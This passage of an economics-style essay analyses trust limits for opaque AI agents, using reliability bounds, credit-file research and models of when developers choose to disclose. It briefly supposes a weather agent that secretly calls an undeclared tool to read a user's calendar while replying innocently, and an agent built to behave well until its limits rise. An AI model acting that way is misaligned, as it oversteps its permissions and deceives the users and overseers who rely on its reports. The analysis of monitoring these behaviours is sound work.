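
Inside evidence can also be very weak. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a mathematical proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. A good development process also proves less than the people who use it tend to think. If an observer knew nothing about a method beforehand, and it has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, the chance that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten therefore leave a one-in-twelve chance of failure, which is too high to justify trusting an agent with $1 million.

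Knowledge of a system's structure doesn't help if it depends on an assumption nobody can check. A developer might show that three separate programs vote on every action, each failing once in a million runs. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicts, because some inputs are hard for everyone. Three agents built on the same language model would presumably fail together even more often. Measuring how often they do would require the long test that the voting was supposed to avoid.

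### When clean tasks are not independent

The bound holds only if the tasks are independent. If 15,000 tasks arrive in 500 batches of 30 near-identical requests, they provide closer to 500 tasks' worth of evidence, and the upper bound rises from 0.02% to 0.6%. Attackers are a worse problem, because they choose inputs that the record doesn't contain.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, worked out how an assessor's confidence changes if the assessor suspects that successes come in runs. In their example, the assessor starts 75% confident that a safety system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Confidence rises at first as tests without failures accumulate, but then falls, because an unreliable system could also produce a very long clean run if the tests were too easy or the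 tester was missing failures. Under these pessimistic assumptions, a few scattered failures can eventually leave the assessor more confident than none, because they show that the tests can detect failures.

For a system that might have no faults at all, confidence levels off instead. If θ is the initial confidence that it is fault-free and φ the suspicion that its successes are positively correlated, confidence approaches about

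θ / (θ + φ)

Suppose θ is 70% and φ is 10%. Confidence can't get past 87.5%, however many clean tasks follow.

This is a much better argument for a fixed ceiling than the zero-failure bound, because here more good behaviour does stop helping. It also shows how observability can help. The shop counts justified complaints, so its record leaves out mistakes that customers didn't notice or didn't report because they benefited, such as a refund they weren't owed. With a log of the agent's actions, the shop can check a few hundred tasks against its own accounts. If it finds no hidden mistakes, φ falls and the ceiling rises. The argument is a reason to open the log, but not to demand the model's weights.

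### When the agent changes

The bound also assumes that the agent stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, and they see no way to be sure it hasn't except to run the software for a long time again. An agent that does 100 tasks a day and gets a new version every month completes at most about 3,000 tasks on each version. At $2 an action, that record justifies a possible loss of only $2,000, and the limit stays there as long as the monthly updates continue.

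The old record is usually worth something. Zhao and colleagues considered a car with 69 million clean miles and a new version of its software. If the assessor is certain the new version is at least as safe, the old miles count in full. At 99% certainty the new version needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than the first version needed from scratch. The 170 million figure is partly due to assuming the worst wherever the assessor hasn't stated a belief. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar limit for a car that moves to new surroundings. With 200 clean scenarios in the new place, adding 1,000 from the old one raises confidence from 84% to only about 90%, and further old scenarios add almost nothing.

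A developer can therefore protect its record by showing what changed between versions. But three of Han's four studies show that small changes can matter.

Han's first study gave 32 invented financial cases to four successive releases of Claude Opus, Anthropic's large model, over 185 days. The cases covered credit, trading, money laundering and portfolio rebalancing, and each release answered every case three times. The second release's usual verdict matched the first's in all 32 cases. The third and fourth releases each matched the first in 29 cases, but not the same 29. Every change was towards caution, such as "hold" instead of "buy", so the newer verdicts may well be better. But a bank that had changed nothing itself could no longer reproduce all its earlier decisions. Claude Opus 5 also rejected requests to set its temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the bank could no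 longer use that setting to try to reproduce them.

The second study kept a small open-weight model and the cases fixed and changed only how many agents worked on each case. With temperature at zero, a single agent and a team of ten each gave the same verdicts every time, but they agreed with each other on only 16 of the 32 cases. So a supplier could change half of an agent's decisions without changing the model. With randomness allowed, Han varied the team from one agent to fifty. Consistency fell from 91% with one agent to 75% with five, then recovered to about 88% with forty. The recovery was misleading, because at forty agents the system sent all eight money-laundering cases for investigation, including some that a single agent had cleared. Larger teams also had more text to read and more agents at each stage, so we can't tell from the study which of these caused the change.

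Han's third study left out the language model and compared two versions of an ordinary credit-scoring formula. Both used the same five variables and cut-offs, but the first was trained on 5,808 records and the second on 7,745. They ranked borrowers almost equally well on 1,937 other applications, but reached different decisions on 23 of them. One applicant's score fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, crossing the 0.55 cut-off and changing a denial into a referral to a human, so reproducing the denial required the saved first version.

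Twenty-three changes in 1,937 is only 1.2%, but if one in fifty such changes were a $10,000 mistake, those mistakes alone would push the failure rate above 0.0002.

### A reproducible agent that approves everyone

Han's fourth study used 32 real credit applications from the same data, of which the older scoring formula had denied 12, referred 10 and approved 10. Han gave each application to a small language model five times, with the temperature set to zero. For every application, the model returned the same verdict and an identically worded record all five times, so an auditor who measured reproducibility would have given it a perfect score.

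It had approved all 32 applications.

The formula's 12 denials don't prove that those applicants would have defaulted, but an agent that approves everybody is useless to a lender. When randomness was allowed, larger teams failed in a different way. With fifty agents, a model with three billion parameters denied 30 of the 32 cases, and one with eight billion referred 30 of the 32. Both models were small, and 32 cases can't show how common the problem is in real lending, but the results do show that a fully observable agent can still perform poorly.

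The min rule handles this correctly as long as the ceiling and the earned level measure different things. The approving agent would have a high ceiling but, once its loans went bad, a low earned level. A platform that counted consistency as good conduct would rate it high on both.

### Where the argument fails

When the stakes are low, the statistics hardly justify a ceiling. If a mistaken refund costs $50 and the benefit is $2, the agent needs a record of 74 refunds without a mistake. The shop's 5,000 tasks were enquiries, which are little evidence of how the agent would handle refunds. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, likewise widens an agent's authority one class of action at a time and does not count evidence from one class towards another. But the shop could have staff check the second agent's first 74 refunds. If all were right, the shop would need some other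 reason to keep the agent on enquiries permanently, such as hidden mistakes or a fault that could affect thousands of refunds at once.

Reversible actions need an even shorter record. If undoing a wrong refund costs $5 of staff time, the acceptable failure rate is 40%, and six clean tasks are enough. The shop must notice the mistake in time, but its own bank statement may provide all the observability it needs.

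The relying party can also limit the loss directly, for example by capping total refunds at $500 a day. The cap holds even when one fault affects every task, which is the case where the bound is weakest. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar approach in British nuclear power, where guidelines told designers never to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further protection needed. About 30,000 tests without a failure can support a claim of that size, so it does not require a 114,000-year wait.

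A relying party can then raise the limit in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", which keeps a fleet's exposure small at first and expands it as safe driving accumulates. An opaque agent's limit could be raised the same way, from $50 refunds to $500 ones. This is much harder where a single failure is both very harmful and permanent, as when an agent publishes a shop's customer records. The shop can't test the agent by letting it publish a few records at a time, so it has to keep the agent away from them or find out more about how it works.

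## Thin credit files and judgement by group average

A shop that cannot tell a good refund agent from a bad one still has to decide what to let it do. If the agent's own record is a poor guide to how it will handle refunds, the shop can sensibly rely on what it knows about agents of that kind. Economists call this statistical discrimination, which means judging an individual partly by the average of a group because the individual's own signal is missing or noisy. It requires no prejudice, and it can be right on average but badly wrong about the best candidates, as happens to many borrowers with thin credit files.

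### How noise pulls an estimate towards the average

The economist Edmund Phelps published the basic model in 1972 to explain why employers might treat workers differently by race or sex. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) simplified the model and criticized some of its conclusions. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022), a survey of the field, still begins with Phelps and with Kenneth Arrow's 1973 work.

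An employer wants to know a worker's true quality but sees only a test score, s, which is the true quality plus a random error. Quality in the worker's group has an average of μ and a standard deviation of σq, and the error has a standard deviation of σe. If both follow a bell curve, the employer's best estimate is

expected quality = (1 − γ)μ + γs, where γ = σq² / (σq² + σe²)

The weight γ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. When scores contain no error, γ is 1 and the group average has no effect. When nearly all the variation is error, γ is close to 0 and the employer might as well ignore the scores.

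In one example, the quality of refund agents averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and two agents score 80. The first has an open log, so the noise in its score has a standard deviation of only 5. Then γ is 100/125, or 0.8, and the shop estimates the agent's quality at 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 80 = 74. The second is opaque, and the noise in its score has a standard deviation of 20, so γ is 100/500, or 0.2, and the estimate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 56. If the shop requires an estimate of at least 65 for refunds, it approves the first agent and refuses the second, although they may be equally good.

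For two agents that score 30, the order reverses, with an estimate of 34 for the open agent and 46 for the opaque one. Noise moves every estimate towards the average, so it hurts opaque agents that test well and helps those that test badly.

| | Open agents (noise 5) | Opaque agents (noise 20) | Perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate after a score of 80 | 74 | 56 | 80 |
| Estimate after a score of 30 | 34 | 46 | 30 |
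| Score needed for an estimate of 65 | 68.75 | 125 | 65 |
| Share of agents approved at a cut-off of 65 | 4.7% | 0.04% | 6.7% |
| Share of agents approved at a cut-off of 45 | 71% | 87% | 69% |

Whether opacity hurts a whole group depends on how high the relying party sets its cut-off. At a cut-off of 65, the shop approves about one open agent in 21 and one opaque agent in 2,500. At a cut-off of 45, which might be enough for answering enquiries, it approves opaque agents more often than open ones, and more often than their quality warrants. A shop that followed its best estimates would therefore use opaque agents in low-stakes jobs and hardly any in high-stakes ones, even without a rule about observability.

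This handicap would not be a true trust ceiling, because averaging reduces ordinary noise as a record grows. If each refund gave a separate reading with a noise of 20, the average of 16 readings would have a noise of 5, and the opaque agent would catch up. The handicap lasts only if every reading shares the same error, such as the overpayments that customers don't report. If that shared error is 20, an agent with an average score of 80 stays at 56 however long its record grows.

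### Is the group worse off, or only its best members?

Aigner and Cain denied that Phelps's basic model describes discrimination in the economic sense, which they defined as a group's average pay not matching its average productivity. If two groups are equally able and differ only in how noisy their test scores are, both earn the same on average. High scorers in the noisier group earn less than equal scorers in the other group, but its low scorers earn more, and the differences cancel out. Some individuals are still underpaid, but Aigner and Cain considered that inevitable wherever tests are imperfect.

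Aigner and Cain found two ways in which the whole group could lose. One is a cut-off, as in the table. In an extreme example adapted from the psychologist R. L. Thorndike, an employer hires only workers of above-average quality, and scores are perfectly reliable for one group and worthless for the other. The employer hires half of the first group and nobody from the second, although half of the second group are also above average. Aigner and Cain thought this fitted college admissions better than the labour market, where wages can fall until a worker of uncertain quality is worth hiring. Permissions are more like admissions, because a shop can't easily give an agent 56/65 of the power to issue refunds, although it can limit the agent to smaller refunds.

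The other way is through the employer's caution. An employer that dislikes uncertainty lowers its estimate in proportion to the uncertainty that remains after the test, σq²(1 − γ), which is 20 for the open agent and 80 for the opaque one. A shop that deducts a tenth of this figure lowers its estimates by 2 and 8 points, so two agents with average scores of 50 are rated 48 and 42.

Aigner and Cain doubted that such discounts could be large. They argued that a big firm can absorb a few mistakes, that less cautious employers will bid for workers whom others undervalue, and that a large discount gives somebody a reason to develop a better test. The argument about absorbing mistakes is weaker for agents, which may all share one fault. The argument about better tests is stronger, since testing an agent better may only require the supplier to share a log.

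Phelps also considered groups with different averages. If the shop believes that opaque agents average 40 rather than 50, its estimate for the opaque agent with a score of 80 drops by 8 points, to 48. The same belief about open agents would lower its estimate for the first agent by only 2 points. So the shop's opinion of the group matters most for the agents it knows least about. Aigner and Cain expected competition to eliminate employers with mistaken opinions, because employers learn how their workers turn out. But they noted that this assumes no group is completely isolated from employers. A shop that never lets an opaque agent issue refunds can't find out that its opinion of opaque agents was wrong.

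### Americans without a credit score

Lenders face the same problem with people who have little or no credit history. *Credit Invisibles* (2015), a report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), gives the best-known estimate. It found that in December 2010 about 26 million adults, or 11.0%, had no record at any of the nationwide credit bureaus. Another 8.3% had a record that was too short or too old for a widely used model to score.

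Ten years later the CFPB roughly halved its estimate of how many adults had no credit record. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) explains that the original data left out people whose records held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. The original method also counted a lender's enquiry about somebody as a credit record, which was a smaller error in the other direction. After both corrections, 5.8% of adults, or 13.5 million, had no record in 2010, and 12.7%, or 29.7 million, had a record that the model could not score.

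The correction mostly moved people from one kind of thin file to another, and the share of adults without a score only fell from 19.3% to 18.4%. The share fell more over time, to 12.5% (about 32 million people) by December 2020. That included 2.7% of adults with no record and 9.8% with an unscored one. The unscored records were stale for 5.9% of adults and had too little information for 3.9%.

Thin files are more common among Black and Hispanic consumers and in low-income neighbourhoods. The CFPB also lists some recent immigrants, young people, and people who have recently divorced or lost a spouse. CFPB (2015) found that the racial and ethnic differences appear early in adult life and persist. All these comparisons predate the correction, and Kambara leaves a new breakdown by group to later work.

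### How much noise costs borrowers

The problem remains for people who have a score, because some scores are much noisier than others. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured the difference for US mortgages. They linked the anonymized credit reports of 50 million consumers from 2009 to 2017 with property records, marketing data on income and ethnicity, and lender information.

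Blattner and Nelson's main difficulty was that a lender sees whether the people it approved repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Any platform with a trust ceiling would have the same problem. To get round it, they checked whether refused applicants later fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards. They also used the fact that banks lend more freely in poorer areas shortly before regulators examine their lending there. The extra loans show how risky the borrowers who only just qualify are. The bank's information is good if these borrowers are much riskier than the average approved borrower, and poor if they are about as risky.

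The first method measured how well a common credit score separates people who later default from those who don't. The measure is 1 if the score always ranks a person who doesn't default above one who does, and 0.5 if it does no better than guessing. It was 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants. For the poorest quarter of applicants it was 0.787, compared with 0.868 for everyone else.

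The second method provided the inputs for a model much like Phelps's, in which risk and noise both follow bell curves. In that model, the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. Blattner and Nelson's variance estimates imply that γ for the credit score alone is about 0.98 for non-minority applicants and 0.87 for minority applicants. Even minority applicants' scores are far more informative than the opaque agent's in the example above, where γ was 0.2.

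Lenders approved 54.5% of non-minority applicants and 37.4% of minority applicants, a gap of 17.1 percentage points. When Blattner and Nelson made minority applicants' scores as precise as everyone else's, without changing their actual risk, the modelled gap shrank to 9.1 points. The share of refusals that were mistakes, because the applicant was a good enough risk, fell from 9.7% to 6.0%.

Low-income applicants gained much less. Their gap fell only from 17.8 to 17.0 points, so Blattner and Nelson's summary that equal precision would roughly halve the disparities holds for only one of their two groups. Low-income applicants' scores were only about 1.2 times as noisy as other people's, and more of the gap came from real differences in risk. Better scores also identified some of the weaker applicants. Mistaken approvals fell from 9.9% to 5.5% of all approvals in this group, while mistaken refusals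 rose from 6.2% to 8.6% of refusals. These estimates are also less certain, because the bank examinations had a less clear effect on lending to low-income borrowers.

The lenders themselves don't appear to have been prejudiced. Among borrowers who only just qualified, 6.9% of minority borrowers defaulted, compared with 6.3% of others. If lenders had held minority applicants to a higher standard, the minority borrowers in this group should have defaulted noticeably less often than the others.

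Better algorithms hardly narrowed the gap in accuracy between groups. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on 219 items from the credit reports of about 365,000 applicants, then tried a separate model for each group, and then gave the groups equal weight. Differences in what the files contained explained about half of the gap. Accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. For agents, this suggests that a new entrant needs more or better evidence, and that a cleverer trust score would not make up for the lack of it.

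### The trap

Blattner and Nelson warn that these differences can perpetuate themselves. People whom lenders refuse have less in their files later, so their scores stay noisy and lenders refuse them again. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", after a theory that unemployment persists because people have been unemployed.

The need to have credit to get credit traps only a minority of people. The CFPB's *Becoming Credit Visible* calls it a Catch-22 for some consumers, but finds that 91% of one age group had acquired a credit record before turning 30. According to the CFPB, almost 80% of those who gain a first record do so before 25, usually through a credit card. Others rely on a co-borrower, or first appear in the files because of an unpaid debt. Many of those who escape the trap therefore do so because somebody else vouches for them or because one lender takes a chance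 on them.

An agent may find it harder to get out from under a trust ceiling. In the model, a record of answering enquiries has a γ close to 0 as evidence about refunds, so the shop's estimate for its second agent stays at the group average however many enquiries the agent answers. AWS promotes agents from reading to writing based on their scores, but the record of an agent that has only read files doesn't show whether it would overwrite the wrong one.

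The relying party also can't correct its opinion of agents it never admits. Blattner and Nelson could track refused applicants because most of them had other loans. A shop can track a refused agent only if the agent issues refunds for another business and that business shares the results.

A new supplier that builds on a well-known model has something like a co-signer, because some of what the shop has learned about that model also applies to the supplier. But the supplier's own instructions and tools can cause failures that the model's other users never see.

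### Small starting limits

Suppose four in five opaque agents are good and get one refund in 1,000 wrong, while the fifth gets one in ten wrong. Each refund an agent handles saves a shop $2 of staff time, and each mistake costs the shop the whole refund. If the shop can't tell which type an agent is, it should expect mistakes on about 2.1% of refunds. On $200 refunds, it would lose an average of $4.16 to mistakes for every $2 it saved, so it should refuse all the agents, including the good ones that would have earned it $1.80 a refund. Staged limits, like those for a new fleet of cars, offer a way to avoid this.

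If the shop lets every agent make 50 refunds of up to $10, even the bad ones are worth using, because their mistakes cost an average of $1 a refund. About 95% of the good agents and 0.5% of the bad ones finish without a mistake, so the shop can separate the two groups by their records, without inspecting how any agent works. Only about one in 740 agents with a clean record is bad, and the average loss on a $200 refund by these agents falls to about 23 cents.

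The trial works only if the shop notices the agent's mistakes and the agent behaves the same way with $200 as with $10. A careless agent probably will behave the same way, but a supplier planning fraud has a strong incentive to make its agent behave well until the limit rises. Outside attackers may also ignore an agent that can send only $10.

A shop must also be willing to give a supplier its first trial. In the example the trial pays for itself, but often it won't, and the supplier can take the resulting record to the shop's competitors. *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?* (Burke, Jamison and colleagues, 2022) cites research on the same problem in lending, where firms may spend too little on learning about borrowers because a credit history also benefits other lenders.

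Credit-builder loans solve this by removing the lender's risk. At the St. Louis credit union that Burke and colleagues studied, the lender put $600 into a locked account. The borrower paid about $54 a month for a year, and the lender released $50 after each payment. The borrower never held money they hadn't already repaid, but the credit bureaus received a payment history as they would for any other instalment loan.

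Burke and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 1,531 members who had expressed interest in the loan. Half could open it at once. The credit union told the other half to complete nearly an hour of online financial education first. Hardly anyone did, and staff didn't enforce it, but the requirement still cut the share who opened a loan within 18 months from 30% to 12%. The researchers used that difference to estimate the loan's effect.

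On average, access to the loan had no detectable effect on whether members had a credit score or on existing scores. The estimated effects were a rise of 1.8 percentage points in the chance of having a score (standard error 1.5) and a fall of 1.9 points in existing scores (standard error 2.7). But the loan had opposite effects on two groups of members. After six months, scores had risen by about 15 points among the third with the least instalment borrowing at the start. They had fallen by about 17 points among the third with the most, who began to miss payments on their other loans. By 18 months there was no clear evidence of such differences.

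The CFPB's *Targeting credit builder loans* (2020), a summary of the same trial, reports a more encouraging result for people with no existing loans. Opening a credit-builder loan made them 24% more likely to have a score. This is compatible with the published average, which covers everyone with access to the loan, including the 70% who never opened one and the large majority who already had a score.

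Small trials therefore seem to help candidates with no record, such as an entrant's first agent. But they can also leave a candidate with a bad record. About 40% of those who took the loan paid more than 30 days late at least once, and a late payment stays on a US credit report for seven years. If a platform treated one early $10 mistake that harshly, a sensible supplier might avoid the trial.

Members who opened the loan improved their scores by 11 points more than members who declined the same offer. Since the loan had no average effect, Burke and colleagues concluded that people whose finances were already improving were more likely to take it. Lenders couldn't use this information because the bureaus recorded the loan as an ordinary one, so Burke and colleagues suggest a separate category. A platform could likewise record which suppliers asked for a supervised trial, as well as how their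 agents performed.

### Where agents differ from borrowers

The biggest difference is that people rarely choose a thin file. A 20-year-old or a recent immigrant has one because of age or circumstance, so Blattner and Nelson could treat the noise in a score as outside the borrower's control. A developer can often choose how much noise there is by publishing a log or keeping it private, and one that keeps it private may have something to hide. The shop should then judge the agent by the average of agents whose developers chose to keep them opaque, which could be well below 50. Noise also weakens the reward for improvement, since a true gain of 10 points raises the opaque agent's estimate by only 2.

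Some developers have less choice than others about how much they can disclose. A small supplier that rents its model or can't afford good logging is in a position closer to the borrower's, and a relying party that treats the missing information as an admission of fault will misjudge it.

Agents also differ from borrowers in that they can be copied. Copies of one agent with the same instructions and tools hardly differ in quality, so σq within that group is close to zero and the average is a good estimate for each copy. The average for all opaque agents is less accurate, because that group includes agents from careful start-ups, careless start-ups and large companies guarding trade secrets. A shop can reduce the error by using narrower groups, such as agents built on the same model by suppliers with similar safeguards.

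Agents have no direct counterpart to the protected groups in this research. US law forbids lenders to use race in a credit score even if it would improve the prediction, and minority borrowers' noisier files are troubling partly because of how they came to be noisier. An agent has no such claim to equal treatment, and a shop that rates every agent without a log lower wrongs nobody in that sense. The agents' suppliers might have a complaint, but it would be about competition.

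## Whether a penalty for silence makes developers open up

A developer that can choose how much outsiders see of its agent will weigh the benefits of showing more against the risks. In some tests of agents, showing more brings no benefit. Red Hat's AgentTrust sends an agent requests that match its declared skills, requests clearly outside them, and near misses, such as asking a weather agent how much snow fell last winter. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 1. If the testers can also see traces, which record the tools the agent called, they use them only to lower the ratings. An agent that uses a declared tool on a request outside its scope loses half its score for that request. A single call to an undeclared tool, on any request, cuts the agent's whole trust score to zero.

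Suppose a user asks the weather agent to schedule a meeting. The agent replies that it can only help with the weather, but first it calls an undeclared tool that reads the user's calendar. It might score 0.95 on its text alone, but it scores 0 with its traces open. An honest agent that gives the same reply scores 0.95 either way, so its developer gains nothing by opening the traces. Opening them also carries a small risk, because a language model decides whether each tool fits a declared skill and could wrongly flag one. Red Hat admits that agents with dozens of tools, some rarely used, are an open problem for the method. With a 4% chance of a false alarm, the honest agent's expected score falls from 0.95 to about 0.91. A developer that cared only about the score would keep its traces closed however well its agent behaved.

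Whether hiding pays in practice depends on what a relying party makes of a 0.95 from an agent whose traces it can't see.

### Why silence can become bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a buyer should assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. Suppose 100 agents have qualities spread evenly from 0 to 100, a shop values each agent at its expected quality, and any developer can prove its agent's quality for free. If the shop first values undisclosed agents at the overall average of 50, every developer with an agent above 50 will disclose its quality. The remaining agents average 25, so developers with agents above 25 disclose too. The average of the rest falls to 12.5, then to about 6, and so on until only the developers of the worst agents stay silent.

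If buyers assume the worst of sellers who stay silent, every seller with something better to show will disclose it, which economists call unravelling. If this worked for AI agents, no platform would need a trust ceiling, because a sensible shop would already place almost no value on an agent whose developer disclosed nothing. But the argument holds only if every developer has proof, the proof is free and impossible to fake, and the shop draws the right conclusion from silence, and each of these conditions can fail.

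### When opening up is expensive

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Robert Verrecchia, in 1983, analysed sellers who must pay to disclose. For a developer, the cost can include lost trade secrets as well as the price of keeping logs. Call it c and measure it in the same points as quality. If developers with agents below some quality x stay silent, the silent agents average x/2. A developer whose agent is exactly at x gets x − c by opening up and x/2 by staying silent, and must be indifferent between them:

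x − c = x/2, so x = 2c

If disclosure costs 10, developers of agents worth less than 20 stay silent, and if it costs 30, developers of agents worth less than 60 do. In both cases unravelling stops partway, and the average value of the undisclosed agents equals the cost of disclosure. At a cost of 50 or more, no developer discloses.

Now suppose the platform imposes a ceiling that limits silent agents to permissions worth 5 points. A developer will open up if its agent's quality minus c is more than 5, so the threshold becomes 5 + c.

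| Per 100 agents | Opening costs 10 | Opening costs 30 | Opening costs 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent without a ceiling | Below 20 | Below 60 | All |
| Silent with a ceiling of 5 | Below 15 | Below 35 | Below 65 |
| Average quality of those still silent | 7.5 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
| Agents that the ceiling opens | 5 | 25 | 35 |
| Extra spending on opening up | 50 | 750 | 2,100 |
| Value lost by holding silent agents to 5 | 37.5 | 437.5 | 1,787.5 |
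| Total loss per newly opened agent | 17.5 | 47.5 | 111 |

The ceiling does make developers open up, raising the share of open agents from 40% to 65% when opening costs 30. But it also limits the 35 agents that stay silent to 5 points' worth of work, although they average 17.5. When opening costs 60, the ceiling leaves even the developer of a perfect agent worse off. Without the ceiling, that developer stayed silent and the shop valued its agent at 50. Now it opens the agent, which the shop values at 100, and is left with 40 after the cost of opening.

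In this example the extra disclosure is a pure loss, because the shop already valued silent agents correctly on average and does nothing useful with the new information. The ceiling is justified only if what the platform learns about each newly opened agent is worth at least the figure in the last row. The information could be worth that much if an open log lets the platform stop a fault that would have corrupted thousands of refunds, or protects customers who had no say in choosing the agent. The information is unlikely to be worth 47.5 points if the agent sorts post.

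Jovanovic went further and concluded that sellers disclose more than is good for society even when nobody penalizes silence. In the example where opening up costs 30, a developer with an agent of quality 70 gains 10 points by opening up, but it spends 30 to move value from other developers to itself. Jovanovic's best policy was to subsidize sales without disclosure, which is the opposite of a trust ceiling. Jovanovic also warned that the result seems to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality. Developers can doctor logs or open only those from an easy job, and a ceiling makes this more tempting. In the same example without a ceiling, passing off a worthless agent as perfect is worth 70 points more than silence, before the cost of the fake. The ceiling raises that to 95.

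The example also suggests how to set the ceiling. If opening up costs 30, silent agents average 30, so a ceiling of 30 changes nothing and a lower one is a penalty. If opening up costs 2, silent agents average 2, so a ceiling of 5 has no effect. As long as the shop is already properly sceptical, a ceiling therefore does little where opening up is cheap and mainly affects cases where it is expensive. A platform rarely knows developers' costs, but it could give a random sample of silent agents supervised work above the ceiling. If they do much better than the ceiling allows for, the ceiling is too low.

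Liability is another way to penalize silence. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, model a company that investors can sue for failing to disclose bad news. The threat crowds out disclosures of good news, because investors can be less suspicious of a silent company when hiding bad news is risky. They find that stricter law can be an efficient way to increase disclosure, particularly when the information is proprietary. For AI agents, such a rule would spare a careful developer with a valuable secret, whereas a trust ceiling penalizes that developer along with everyone else who stays silent. The rule would work only if someone eventually found out what a developer knew and could collect damages, which is unlikely when the developer is an anonymous operator on a rented server.

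### Developers that cannot open up

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye considered firms that stay silent because they have nothing to disclose. An outsider can't tell them apart from firms that are hiding something, so unravelling stops even if disclosure is free.

Suppose 25 of the 100 agents belong to developers that can't produce the evidence, perhaps because they rent a model whose owner won't share it. These agents average 50, the same as the others. The other 75 developers can open up for free. In equilibrium, those with agents below about 33 stay silent and blend in with the developers that can't open up. There are 25 such agents, with an average of about 17, so all 50 silent agents together average about 33, and no developer that can open up would gain by switching.

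With a ceiling of 5, about 21 more of the able developers open up, and only about four, whose agents are nearly worthless, keep hiding. Almost all the developers still silent are now ones that can't open up. The silent group's average quality rises to about 44, while the platform treats it as 5. The more able developers a ceiling induces to open up, the more the platform underrates those that can't. A platform could reduce this error by accepting substitute evidence from developers that can prove they have no access to the usual kind, but able developers would then try to pass as unable.

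### The incentive to build a better agent

So far the quality of each agent has been fixed, but developers also decide how much to spend on improving it. Shelly Lundberg and Richard Startz showed in 1983 that when employers' tests measure one group of workers less accurately, those workers gain less from training and so train less. The group actually becomes less productive on average, even though it began with equal ability.

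In the noisy-signal example, the shop credited an open agent with 80% of a change in its quality and an opaque one with 20%. Suppose improving an agent by e points costs its developer e²/20 points, so each further point costs more than the last. The developer will keep improving the agent until the next point costs as much as the credit it brings.

| Agent | Credit for one point of improvement | Improvement | Cost | Net gain to developer and shop together |
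|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly observed | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Open | 0.8 | 8 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Opaque | 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Opaque, held down by a ceiling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once an opaque agent has reached its trust ceiling, its developer has no reason to improve it unless fewer mistakes would save the developer money. Until then, the developer still has an incentive to improve it.

Taking away an opaque developer's profit from improvements adds very little to its reason for opening up, although a ceiling's supporters can answer that the developer should open up and collect the larger reward. An opaque developer keeps only 0.2 points of profit from improving its agent (0.4 of credit minus 0.2 of cost), while an open one keeps 3.2. The ceiling removes the 0.2, so it makes opening up more attractive by only that amount. It also destroys a net gain of 1.8 points for every developer that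 stays opaque, most of which would have gone to the shop. A newly opened agent that makes the full 10-point improvement contributes a net gain of only 5 points, well short of the 17.5 needed to justify the ceiling when opening costs 10. Improvements would have to be much cheaper than in this example, or worth much more to outsiders, to make up the difference.

Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury showed in 1993 that low expectations can also cause the poor quality that seems to justify them. Suppose permission to issue refunds is worth $100,000 to a supplier, and a shop can set an easy test or a hard one. Careful agents pass the easy test 90% of the time and careless ones 40%, so being careful is worth half of $100,000, or $50,000. Careful agents pass the hard test 10% of the time and careless ones never do, so being careful is worth only $10,000. If 70% of suppliers can build a careful agent for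 less than $50,000, but only 15% can do it for less than $10,000, either of two situations can last:

- The shop expects 70% of agents to be careful and sets the easy test. Care then pays for 70% of suppliers, and the shop turns out to be right.
- The shop expects 15% to be careful. The easy test would admit about five careless agents for every two careful ones, so it sets the hard test. Care then pays for only 15% of suppliers, and the shop is right again.

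The suppliers are identical in both cases. A binding ceiling works like a test that nobody can pass, so a platform that imposes one because it expects opaque agents to be careless may well make them careless. The workers in Coate and Loury's model couldn't leave their group, but a developer can leave the opaque group if it can afford to open up. Coate and Loury also warned that quotas can backfire, because an employer that has to fill one may lower its standard so far that effort is again not worthwhile. The same could happen if a platform helped new developers by exempting them from its tests.

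### Whether people notice silence

Sellers have a good reason to stay silent if buyers don't think about why they are silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a laboratory game in which one player had private information and could reveal it to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Informed players' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and those who expected to get away with silence withheld more.

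The case for a ceiling is much stronger when the shop doesn't treat silence as a bad sign. Suppose opening up costs 10 and the shop values every silent agent at 50. Developers with agents below 60 then stay quiet, and the shop overvalues those agents by 20 points on average. With a ceiling of 10, only agents below 20 stay silent, and they average 10, which is the same result a sceptical shop would get without a rule. A moderate ceiling can therefore make up for a lack of scepticism without being a penalty, although a ceiling of 5 would still undervalue silent agents.

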